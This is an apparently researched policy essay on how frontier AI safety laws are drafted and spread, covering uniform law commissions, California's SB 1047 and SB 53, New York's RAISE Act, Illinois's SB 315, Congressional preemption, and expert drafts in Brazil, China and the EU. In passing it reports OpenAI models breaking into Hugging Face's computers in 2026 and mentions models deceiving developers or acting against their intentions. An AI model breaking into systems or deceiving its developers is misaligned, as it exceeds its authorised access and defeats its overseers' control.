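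White saw a similar conflict over consumer loans. Consumer advocates argued that borrowers would gladly pay a little more for protection against unfair treatment if they defaulted. Lenders asked who was speaking for the 97 per cent who never default and would pay more for credit. White thought both sides were honest and did not take a side. Like Schwartz and Scott, he concluded that the commission and the institute were badly suited to such disputes. This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about capture, because even a perfectly balanced committee would have the same disagreement. The commission's act on personal data met the same problem in 2021, when Consumer Reports' *The Uniform Law Commission privacy model bill is a disaster* warned that passing the act could be worse than doing nothing.

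Some deference to expert drafters still makes sense. People who disagree widely about the total risk may agree on a cheap measure, such as protecting a model from theft. Legislators also face the same uncertainty as drafters, with less knowledge. Drafters can help by offering alternatives for each legislature to choose from. White expected them to offer two rules for lenders who sell repossessed goods carelessly. One would cancel the borrower's remaining debt, and the other would reduce it only by the loss the borrower could prove. But consumer groups would then have to argue the point in every state, which few can afford.

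### Technical and political parts of an AI safety statute

Rubin later argued in *Legislative Methodology* that politics leaves more room for expertise than people assume, because virtually every statute has a "policy space" where political considerations are weak and legislators are open to reasoned argument. In an AI safety statute, a single clause can contain both technical and political questions.

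| Clause | Questions experts can help answer | Choices for elected officials |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | How likely are disasters of different sizes? | How much harm justifies special duties? |
| Incident deadline | How soon can a developer detect and explain a failure? | How many false alarms are worth an earlier warning? |
| Audit method | Which tests reveal a dangerous ability? | What failure rate is acceptable, and who appoints the auditor? |

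The casualty threshold is the most political of the three. The usual American figures are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which makes one casualty equivalent to $20 million. Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Nothing in computer science makes 50 the right number. A threshold of ten would make developers plan for more kinds of harm at greater cost, and legislators can weigh that tradeoff as well as professors can.

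A deadline for reporting incidents depends more on facts. Engineers could tell legislators how much a developer usually knows about a failure after one day, three days and 15 days. If most first-day reports turned out to describe harmless faults, a small agency might prefer to wait for better information. An agency that could warn hospitals or power companies might want the early reports anyway.

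Audits need the most expertise, but they also involve a political choice. Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with a weapon, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, at least one attempt would have succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Specialists can judge whether the attempts resembled a real attacker's, but whether a rate just under 1 per cent is acceptable depends partly on how much risk the public will tolerate. A law that lets a technical body choose the method without setting an acceptable rate also lets that body decide what rate is acceptable.

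Drafters could make these choices visible by leaving the number in square brackets and adding a note on the effects of different values. Uniform acts already use brackets for local details such as agency names.

### Who is missing from the drafting room

Open meetings do not ensure a balanced audience. Hillebrand analysed the list of observers for the revision of the code's article on secured loans in July 1994. Of the 82 people on it, 49 represented business, 19 came from neutral bodies such as universities, and only seven were friendly to consumers. For the draft on software contracts that became UCITA, 26 of 36 observers represented industry. Hillebrand classified the lawyers herself, by their listed areas of practice, and was one of the few consumer advocates attending, but the imbalance is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

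The commission excluded no one, but attending was expensive. Drafting took three to five years, and the meetings moved from city to city, so a local volunteer might be able to attend only one. Few consumer groups had staff who knew commercial law. In many of the meetings Hillebrand attended, observers voted informally before the committee did, which favored groups that could send several people. A lone advocate who objected to clause after clause could also seem like a nuisance, while an industry could divide its objections among several speakers.

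The drafters' experience was narrow too. Nine of the 12 members of the committee for the secured loans article were private or corporate lawyers, who had probably never needed to borrow from the kind of lender that poor families use. Hillebrand cites a borrower who refinanced a loan to get $200 and paid about $1,200 for it over three years. Hillebrand had never seen a member argue for an individual client, and she worried that the members did not know such problems existed.

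The same thing could happen with AI. The commission says its observers represent legal organisations and interests "that will be subject to the proposed laws". Under a frontier AI act, those interests would be the developers, not the people the act protects. A hospital that might lose its computers in a cyberattack has no particular reason to follow the drafting.

People in poorer countries have even less say. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, had joined none. Their interests may differ from California's. A country with few doctors might lose more from a rule that blocks the release of a capable model anyone could download, but it might also be less able to cope with an AI-assisted epidemic. Defenders can fairly say that Californian legislators answer to Californians and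 that no legislature consults the whole world, but this also means that a vote in Sacramento cannot show that people elsewhere accept the level of risk it allows.

### Evidence that wider participation changes texts

Published drafts can attract useful suggestions. In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders posted successive drafts of a new constitution online and invited comments. The political scientist Alexander Hudson later compared the public's proposals with the drafts and found that about one in ten proposals led to a change. Parliament never adopted the constitution, although two thirds of voters supported it in an advisory referendum. Public criticism also improved the emergency health powers act of 2001.

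In 1995 a Uniform Law Commission committee proposed that the drafters of the sales, software and secured loans articles stop considering consumers altogether. The commission's executive committee refused and ordered subcommittees on consumer issues instead. By 1997 the secured loans draft let borrowers who proved a violation recover their legal fees if the contract let the lender recover its own. The drafters had also agreed to tackle cases in which a lender buys repossessed goods cheaply from itself and charges the borrower for the shortfall. They rejected a broader proposal to credit borrowers with a fair price in every sale. Consumer advocates won some changes, but the subcommittees also created more meetings that the advocates had to pay to attend.

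Written reasons can narrow a clause without changing its words. The 1990 revision let a bank check a customer's balance at any point in the day, so the bank could apparently deduct cheques before adding that day's deposits and collect more fees for bounced cheques. The commission's representatives said they had never intended this. California and West Virginia therefore published official comments with their statutes saying that a bank doing this would not be acting in good faith. If an AI act carried a similar comment on its casualty threshold, the drafters would have to explain why they chose 50 rather than 10.

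Citizens' assemblies can include people who would never attend a drafting meeting. The organisers choose members by lot, pay them and arrange for experts to brief them. In France, 150 people worked on climate policy from October 2019 to June 2020, and lawyers helped them put proposals into statutory language. The government weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens had more success. It recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban the next year. But opinion was already shifting, so the assembly may not deserve all the credit.

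Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI in 2024 but asked them for general recommendations, not legal text. An assembly could not design an audit, but it could consider how many deaths should trigger special duties or what failure rate is acceptable. Drafters could then write its answers into a bill. The French assembly took about nine months, less than the year the commission normally spends on study before it starts drafting. Members would depend heavily on whoever briefed them, so the organisers would need experts from both sides of the dispute over how dangerous AI is.

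## How frontier AI safety laws spread from California to New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws with nearly identical definitions, although no official drafting body wrote a shared text. Legislators and campaign groups adapted one state's bill for the next. This process took 29 months, from the introduction of California's first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 to the signing of Illinois's law in July 2026. The Uniform Law Commission needs at least 36 months to write a single act, before any state considers it.

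### SB 1047 and the veto

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and the outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it are called its sponsors. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk; Economic Security California Action, a campaign group; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. The committee analyses do not record who wrote each clause, so it is unclear how much of the bill the sponsors wrote.

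SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer had to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the state could fine its developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

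Staff of a California State Assembly committee called the bill's duties "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry. But specialists in European law told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The EU's legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power or duties for computing providers.

When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it focused on large models and applied strict standards to their most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the models in high-risk settings. But he did not accept that California should leave the subject to Washington, and said a state law "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. Wiener and the sponsors could reasonably expect him to sign a narrower bill.

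### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom then appointed an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. It cited tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a reason to make AI developers disclose their risk assessments. It also recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

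SB 53 was already before the legislature as a more modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener expanded it to carry out the report's recommendations. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

Some clauses follow the report closely. For example, SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is already public in much the same form, which writes the idea of marginal risk into law. But legislators went against the experts on which companies to cover. The report cautioned against tests based on a developer's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. Legislators added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 and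 raised it to $500 million in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report's warning in their letter opposing the bill.

Legislators made most of the September changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped the independent audit. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

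Another September change, which narrowed what developers must report, attracted less notice than the smaller fine but may matter more. The California State Assembly's July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage. Under the final law, developers must report these events only if they cause death or bodily injury. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, apparently without injuring anyone. SB 53 might not require a developer to report such an event unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or the harm was large enough to count as catastrophic.

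### What New York and Illinois copied and changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The version passed in June was stricter than California's eventual law. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which were also SB 1047's maximum fines for the cheapest model that bill covered. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output).

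Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law adopts California's criteria for which models and developers to cover and cuts the fines to a tenth of their original size. New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill borrowed even California's computing project, proposing a consortium to develop a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Legislators left the cluster out of SB 315, the bill they eventually passed. The House approved SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026),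 Scott Wisor was among the advocates who helped shape the bill, and he is policy director of Secure AI, which had co-sponsored California's SB 53.

Dougherty photographed Governor JB Pritzker signing the bill on 6 July 2026, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the date as 7 July. The law is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

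In the table, "same" means that a provision matches California's.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fuller duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
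| Published safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year, with fees |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

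Illinois took its definitions from California and its reporting deadline and fines from New York. Its list of ten subjects that a safety framework must cover has the same items as California's, in the same order. Illinois also copied "theft by false pretense", a term from California's criminal law, even though its own theft statute uses the word "deception". California's legislators had substituted the term for "theft by deception" in July 2025. Pham and colleagues' software would almost certainly class the Illinois act as highly similar to California's SB 53.

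The changes mostly strengthen enforcement. Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A privately held developer must disclose every owner of 5 per cent or more. Large developers also share the cost of administering the law, which helps answer the common objection that new regulatory duties burden the state budget. But Illinois kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so developers must report the same few events in less time than California allows.

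A developer that sells one model nationwide must follow the strictest of the three laws on each point. According to Dougherty, legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, although they have only about 20 per cent of the population. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard". The states created this standard by copying one another's laws, as they did with the early privacy laws.

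A Massachusetts bill uses the same computation and revenue tests, but Michigan's HB 4668 uses spending tests instead. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on such models over a year. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

### The audit requirement

SB 1047's audit requirement did not become law because the bill was vetoed. The expert report later also favoured outside evaluation, although people who commented on a draft warned that there were few qualified auditors and no settled standards for them to apply.

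SB 53 had no audit requirement until an Assembly committee added one on 16 July 2025. Committee staff argued that developers should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. To address the complaint that auditors were scarce, they delayed the requirement until 2030, reasoning that a future legal requirement would create a market for audits. The bill still contained the requirement when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered it on 20 August, but legislators had removed the requirement by 5 September. SB 53 now requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. New York's bill had an audit requirement from the start but also lost it, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

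Illinois enacted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than the one California had rejected. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

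The audit checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework and to the act's other disclosure rules, not whether the model is safe. Wisor pointed out that a developer could promise four precautions and take all four, and an evaluator could confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". California's deleted version was slightly more demanding because the auditor would also have judged whether the framework was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices.

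TechNet, a trade group, objected in Illinois that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The objection is weaker against audits that check whether a company did what it said it would do, which is closer to ordinary compliance work.

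The delay and limited scope probably don't explain why the requirement survived in Illinois, because California's version had a longer delay and a similar scope. The political situation had changed more than the requirement itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 while it was in the legislature, so TechNet lacked the support of two of the companies that would be audited. In April 2026, Anthropic had also restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos as evidence that the dangers were not theoretical.

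### Complete model acts that found no sponsor

The state laws grew out of bills that already had a legislator behind them. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, instead tried the more traditional method of writing a complete federal act and then looking for a sponsor. It published one model act in 2024 and another in 2025. The acts would have required developers to get a government permit for the most dangerous AI systems and given officials emergency powers to halt work on them.

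No member of Congress appears to have introduced either text. None of the three state laws includes a permit or an emergency power to stop development. All three use a computation test, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set a threshold of 10^26, so the test isn't evidence that legislators borrowed from the group. Perhaps the closest proposal in Congress was a September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which has not become law. It would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

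The Center for AI Policy, which had wanted permits, is listed as a supporter of SB 53, a law that mainly requires disclosure. The model acts may have helped SB 53 by making it look reasonable in comparison, but it is hard to find evidence that they did. SB 1047 would have had the same effect, and far more California legislators had read it.

A complete draft with the opposite emphasis may have come closer to what Congress is considering. *Be It Enacted*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a federal act that combined transparency rules for frontier developers with a three-year "learning period" for AI regulation. General laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, would still have applied to AI. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 also proposed to preempt state laws for three years, though the match may be a coincidence because three years is an obvious choice.

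### Why developers came to support the shared text

Trade groups for the technology industry opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but individual developers changed their positions at different times. Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework in 2025, while legislators were still discussing the state bills. Like the framework, SB 53 relies on published safety plans and exempts smaller companies. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, a subject that CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's framework.

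In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued mainly that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and would protect those practices from competitive pressure, which might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic contrasted this approach with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, shifted its position later and went further. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead by passing "aligned frameworks". On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under its "reverse federalism", Congress would codify recent and pending state laws, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional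 leaders the same week.

OpenAI's support made clear commercial sense, although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as a sudden change of heart. Congress had failed to stop the states from legislating, and a developer that already had to obey California's law would lose little if other states copied it. Latham & Watkins told developers that Illinois's law would require no significant new spending for more than a year. A state that adopts the shared text is also less likely to write a harsher law.

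Supporters can fairly read the three laws as agreement on sound practice. Developers, legislators and safety groups all came to accept that a company should assess severe risks, publish its plan for managing them and report serious failures. Making these commitments enforceable is a real change, because a developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. Not every company was already following these practices, either. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. A law could require the other four to do more than they were doing.

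A less flattering reading is that legislators settled for what the leading companies already did. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The final laws leave out most of the proposed duties that would have gone well beyond those commitments: the shutdown power, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the checks on computing customers. A developer must describe its approach to testing, but no state sets a standard the tests must meet. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the fuller duties.

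The second reading explains more of what is in the laws. Their requirements closely match existing company policies and omit most of what companies disliked, which would be odd if legislators had simply worked out what sound practice required. The Illinois audit is the main exception, and an important one. The three states' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach it independently. CSIS notes that many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, worked on the state bills and the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the California report and the European code.

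### Evidence from the first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the state has published little about how well developers comply. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and the attorney general, who receives whistleblowers' complaints, must each publish their first annual summary by 1 January 2027. The summaries will not identify companies. If a summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had no serious failures, had some but did not report them, or had only failures that fell outside the law's narrow definition of an incident.

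The best-known dispute so far is over the wording of OpenAI's published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI had rated as high. The group argued that, at that rating, the framework required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it had complied with the law.

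No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because they can usually argue that they complied, whereas a precise framework gives the attorney general something to enforce. In July 2025, California proposed requiring auditors to judge a framework's clarity, which would have reduced the advantage of vagueness. Illinois's auditors will have no express duty to do so.

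### The dispute in Congress

Congress could undo much of this work or extend it to the whole country. A first attempt in Congress to stop state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium, failed in 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, reports that by November House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill. President Trump supported it. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that several Republicans objected to taking power from the states, and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the provision.

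Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress would have to enact it, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, concluded that overriding state laws (preemption) would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

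Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered such a compromise in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set federal rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covers topics such as workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But Bullock (2026) concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would preempt so many state AI laws.

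The effect of a federal law on state rules depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor requires every developer to meet the national rules but lets states demand more, while a ceiling prevents states from going further. Developers generally want a ceiling, since a floor would leave them with several sets of rules to follow. Anthropic's leaked draft contained a partial ceiling.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes partial preemption of state laws on frontier AI. Federal law would override state law only if it met a list of minimum conditions, and only on the functions it had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting evaluators. Private evaluators would need government approval, and the government would keep the power to act if they failed. The drawback is that developers and states would probably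 have to go to court to establish where each federal function ended.

Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules are substantially equivalent or stricter and include independent audits. California's SB 53 has a similar clause for incident reports, without the audit condition. Illinois could therefore keep its audits if Congress made California's law a minimum standard that states could exceed. If Congress instead barred states from exceeding that standard, the audits would probably end, possibly before the first one had taken place.

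By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals or the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed later. The state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down, and developers have about a year to prepare for Illinois's audits.

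## AI laws and codes drafted by experts in Brazil, China and the European Union

Public authorities in Brazil and the European Union, unlike those in the American states, appointed outside experts to draft AI rules. Two groups of Chinese scholars drafted complete AI laws without any known commission from the state. Only the European text has gained legal effect so far.

### Brazil's commission of jurists

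On 17 February 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a single replacement for three AI bills already before the Senate. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. The 18 members were legal specialists, so engineers and computer scientists could contribute mainly as witnesses or in writing.

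According to the transcript of the commission's last meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), 12 panels of witnesses spoke over four days in April and May. The commission also received 102 written submissions and held a two-day seminar in June on AI regulation in other countries. It needed a second period of 120 days, and finished on 6 December 2022 with a unanimous draft of just over 40 articles and a report of more than 900 pages explaining its choices.

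One member, Fabrício de Mota Alves, told the meeting that the commission's text might have more legitimacy than the bill the elected Chamber of Deputies had sent to the Senate, because the commission had heard so many people. Another, Thiago Sombra, called the draft a starting point that legislators would have to debate and change, which better describes what has happened since.

The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, put extra duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and gave people the right to an explanation and a human review of decisions that affected them. The resulting bill followed the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). The jurists' text barely mentions general-purpose AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models,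 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only six days before the jurists finished.

### What the Senate changed

Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee on AI took it up and extended its deadline five times. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments before the committee voted on 5 December 2024, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The committee accepted 85 of them, though it accepted more than two thirds of those only in part.

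*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) compared the versions of the bill and found that the jurists' basic structure survived. The paper was written for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that supported the bill and whose co-director, Bruno Bioni, had sat on the commission. The senators dropped the single AI regulator and divided enforcement among existing agencies, coordinated by the national data protection authority (ANPD). Industries had wanted this because they feared a powerful new agency. At the request of the national industry confederation, the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, also removed rules on mass layoffs.

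An earlier attempt to hold the committee vote had failed. The left-wing news site Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation, along with resistance from the right. Gomes then made concessions on online speech to get the bill through. The revised bill no longer let regulators cite a threat to the integrity of information as a reason to classify further uses of AI as high-risk.

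The senators made the bill's copyright rules stricter. The jurists had written a narrow exception that let research bodies, museums and some others analyse protected works by computer. The Senate's version requires commercial developers to disclose which protected works they used and to pay the owners, who can also refuse permission. Well-known musicians and actors campaigned for these provisions.

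The rules that matter most for frontier models also date from the Senate stage. According to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary by the lower house (Câmara dos Deputados), the developer of a generative AI system must assess its risk before putting it on the market. If the system poses a systemic risk, the developer must also describe the model, document its risks and summarise its training data. But in the last week the committee deleted a broader duty for developers of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before commercial release.

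The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face hack of 2026, which began during testing. It exempts national defence too, so its ban on autonomous weapons would seem not to apply to the armed forces, the most likely users of such weapons.

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll-call vote. The record lists four senators as opposed, although some later accounts describe the vote as unanimous.

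### Two years in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, where a special committee began a new round of hearings. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied the 12 hearings held between May and September, partly to see whether they raised subjects the Senate had not discussed. In December 2025 the government added a second bill to set up the enforcement system, because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose laws that give duties to executive agencies. That bill would let the ANPD issue binding rules on incident reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance*. When deciding which further uses are high-risk, regulators would have to consider the danger of systemic harm to cybersecurity.

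The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to have a final report by 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May. They missed both dates, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June, Motta said the report was unfinished and he still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement with the Senate would save time, because the Senate must consider any changes the Chamber makes.

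By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described what it would require of AI developers. Developers therefore still have no duties under the text that the jurists finished four years ago.

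Copyright has become the most contentious part of the bill, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Technology companies say that compulsory payment, which goes further than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States, would push AI training abroad. Creators reply that companies will otherwise profit from their work without paying for it. Both have a reasonable case, but their dispute has little to do with catastrophic risk. When a legislature puts every AI question into one bill, a dispute over royalties can delay the safety rules.

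Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have made rules for their own sectors. Since August 2026, for example, the Federal Council of Medicine has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The telecommunications regulator requires operators to follow eight principles when they use AI, and the ANPD is supervising trials by three companies. These measures govern particular uses of AI and do not cover how developers train or test frontier models.

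### Two Chinese drafts without a commission

In June 2023 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Two months later, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a complete model AI law. The team labelled it an expert proposal, and the state had no obligation to use it, though some foreign readers took it as a sign of official thinking because of the academy's status.

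Zhou's draft relied mainly on a negative list of higher-risk AI activities. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide AI on the list would need a government permit, while other providers would only have to register. A new national AI office would run the system. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, would also have to manage safety risks, set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders and publish regular reports on their social responsibility. The team published a second version in April 2024.

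A rival group of scholars from several institutions published its own draft in March 2024. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who also served on the United Nations' AI advisory body, led the group. The draft had 96 articles and used a category called critical AI instead of a negative list. The category covered AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives or freedom, and foundation models above a level of computation, size or use that the government would set. Developers of critical AI would have to create a dedicated safety team, assess risks regularly and prepare for emergencies.

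The two drafts differ most on when the state would intervene. Zhou's would let officials stop a listed project by refusing a permit, a power that no American frontier law contains. Zhang's would generally let developers go ahead but require them to meet continuing safety duties, which is closer to the European approach. A permit gives the state more control over a dangerous model, but its effectiveness depends on the list. If officials added a new kind of model too late, its developers would already have trained it.

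The scholars' chance to influence an AI law later shrank. The State Council again listed an AI law in its legislative plan for 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only general legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's five-year plan of September 2023 had not named an AI law among its priority bills. China still had no comprehensive AI law at the end of 2025.

Later measures contain little of the scholars' distinctive language. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Both drafts contain similar aims, but so do years of Chinese policy documents. The article has no negative list, permit or category of critical AI. The 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content came from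 government departments and deal with a narrower problem.

Chinese ministries consult scholars privately, so the drafts may have influenced officials in ways that comparing texts cannot detect. The drafts have also given foreign researchers, who translated both, an unusually detailed view of the options under discussion. But developers in China must follow rules that regulators wrote themselves. The most important are the interim measures on generative AI, which require a security assessment and a registration for many services offered to the public. Officials finished those measures before Zhou's team published its first draft.

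### How the European code gained legal effect

After ChatGPT appeared, European legislators hurried to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, as CSIS recounts. The resulting duties were broad. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Legislators left the details, such as which tests to run and how to decide that a risk is acceptable, to a code of practice.

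The code acquired its legal role in stages.

1. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, told the EU's AI Office to encourage and help with the drafting of a code, which was to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the European Commission could write common rules itself.
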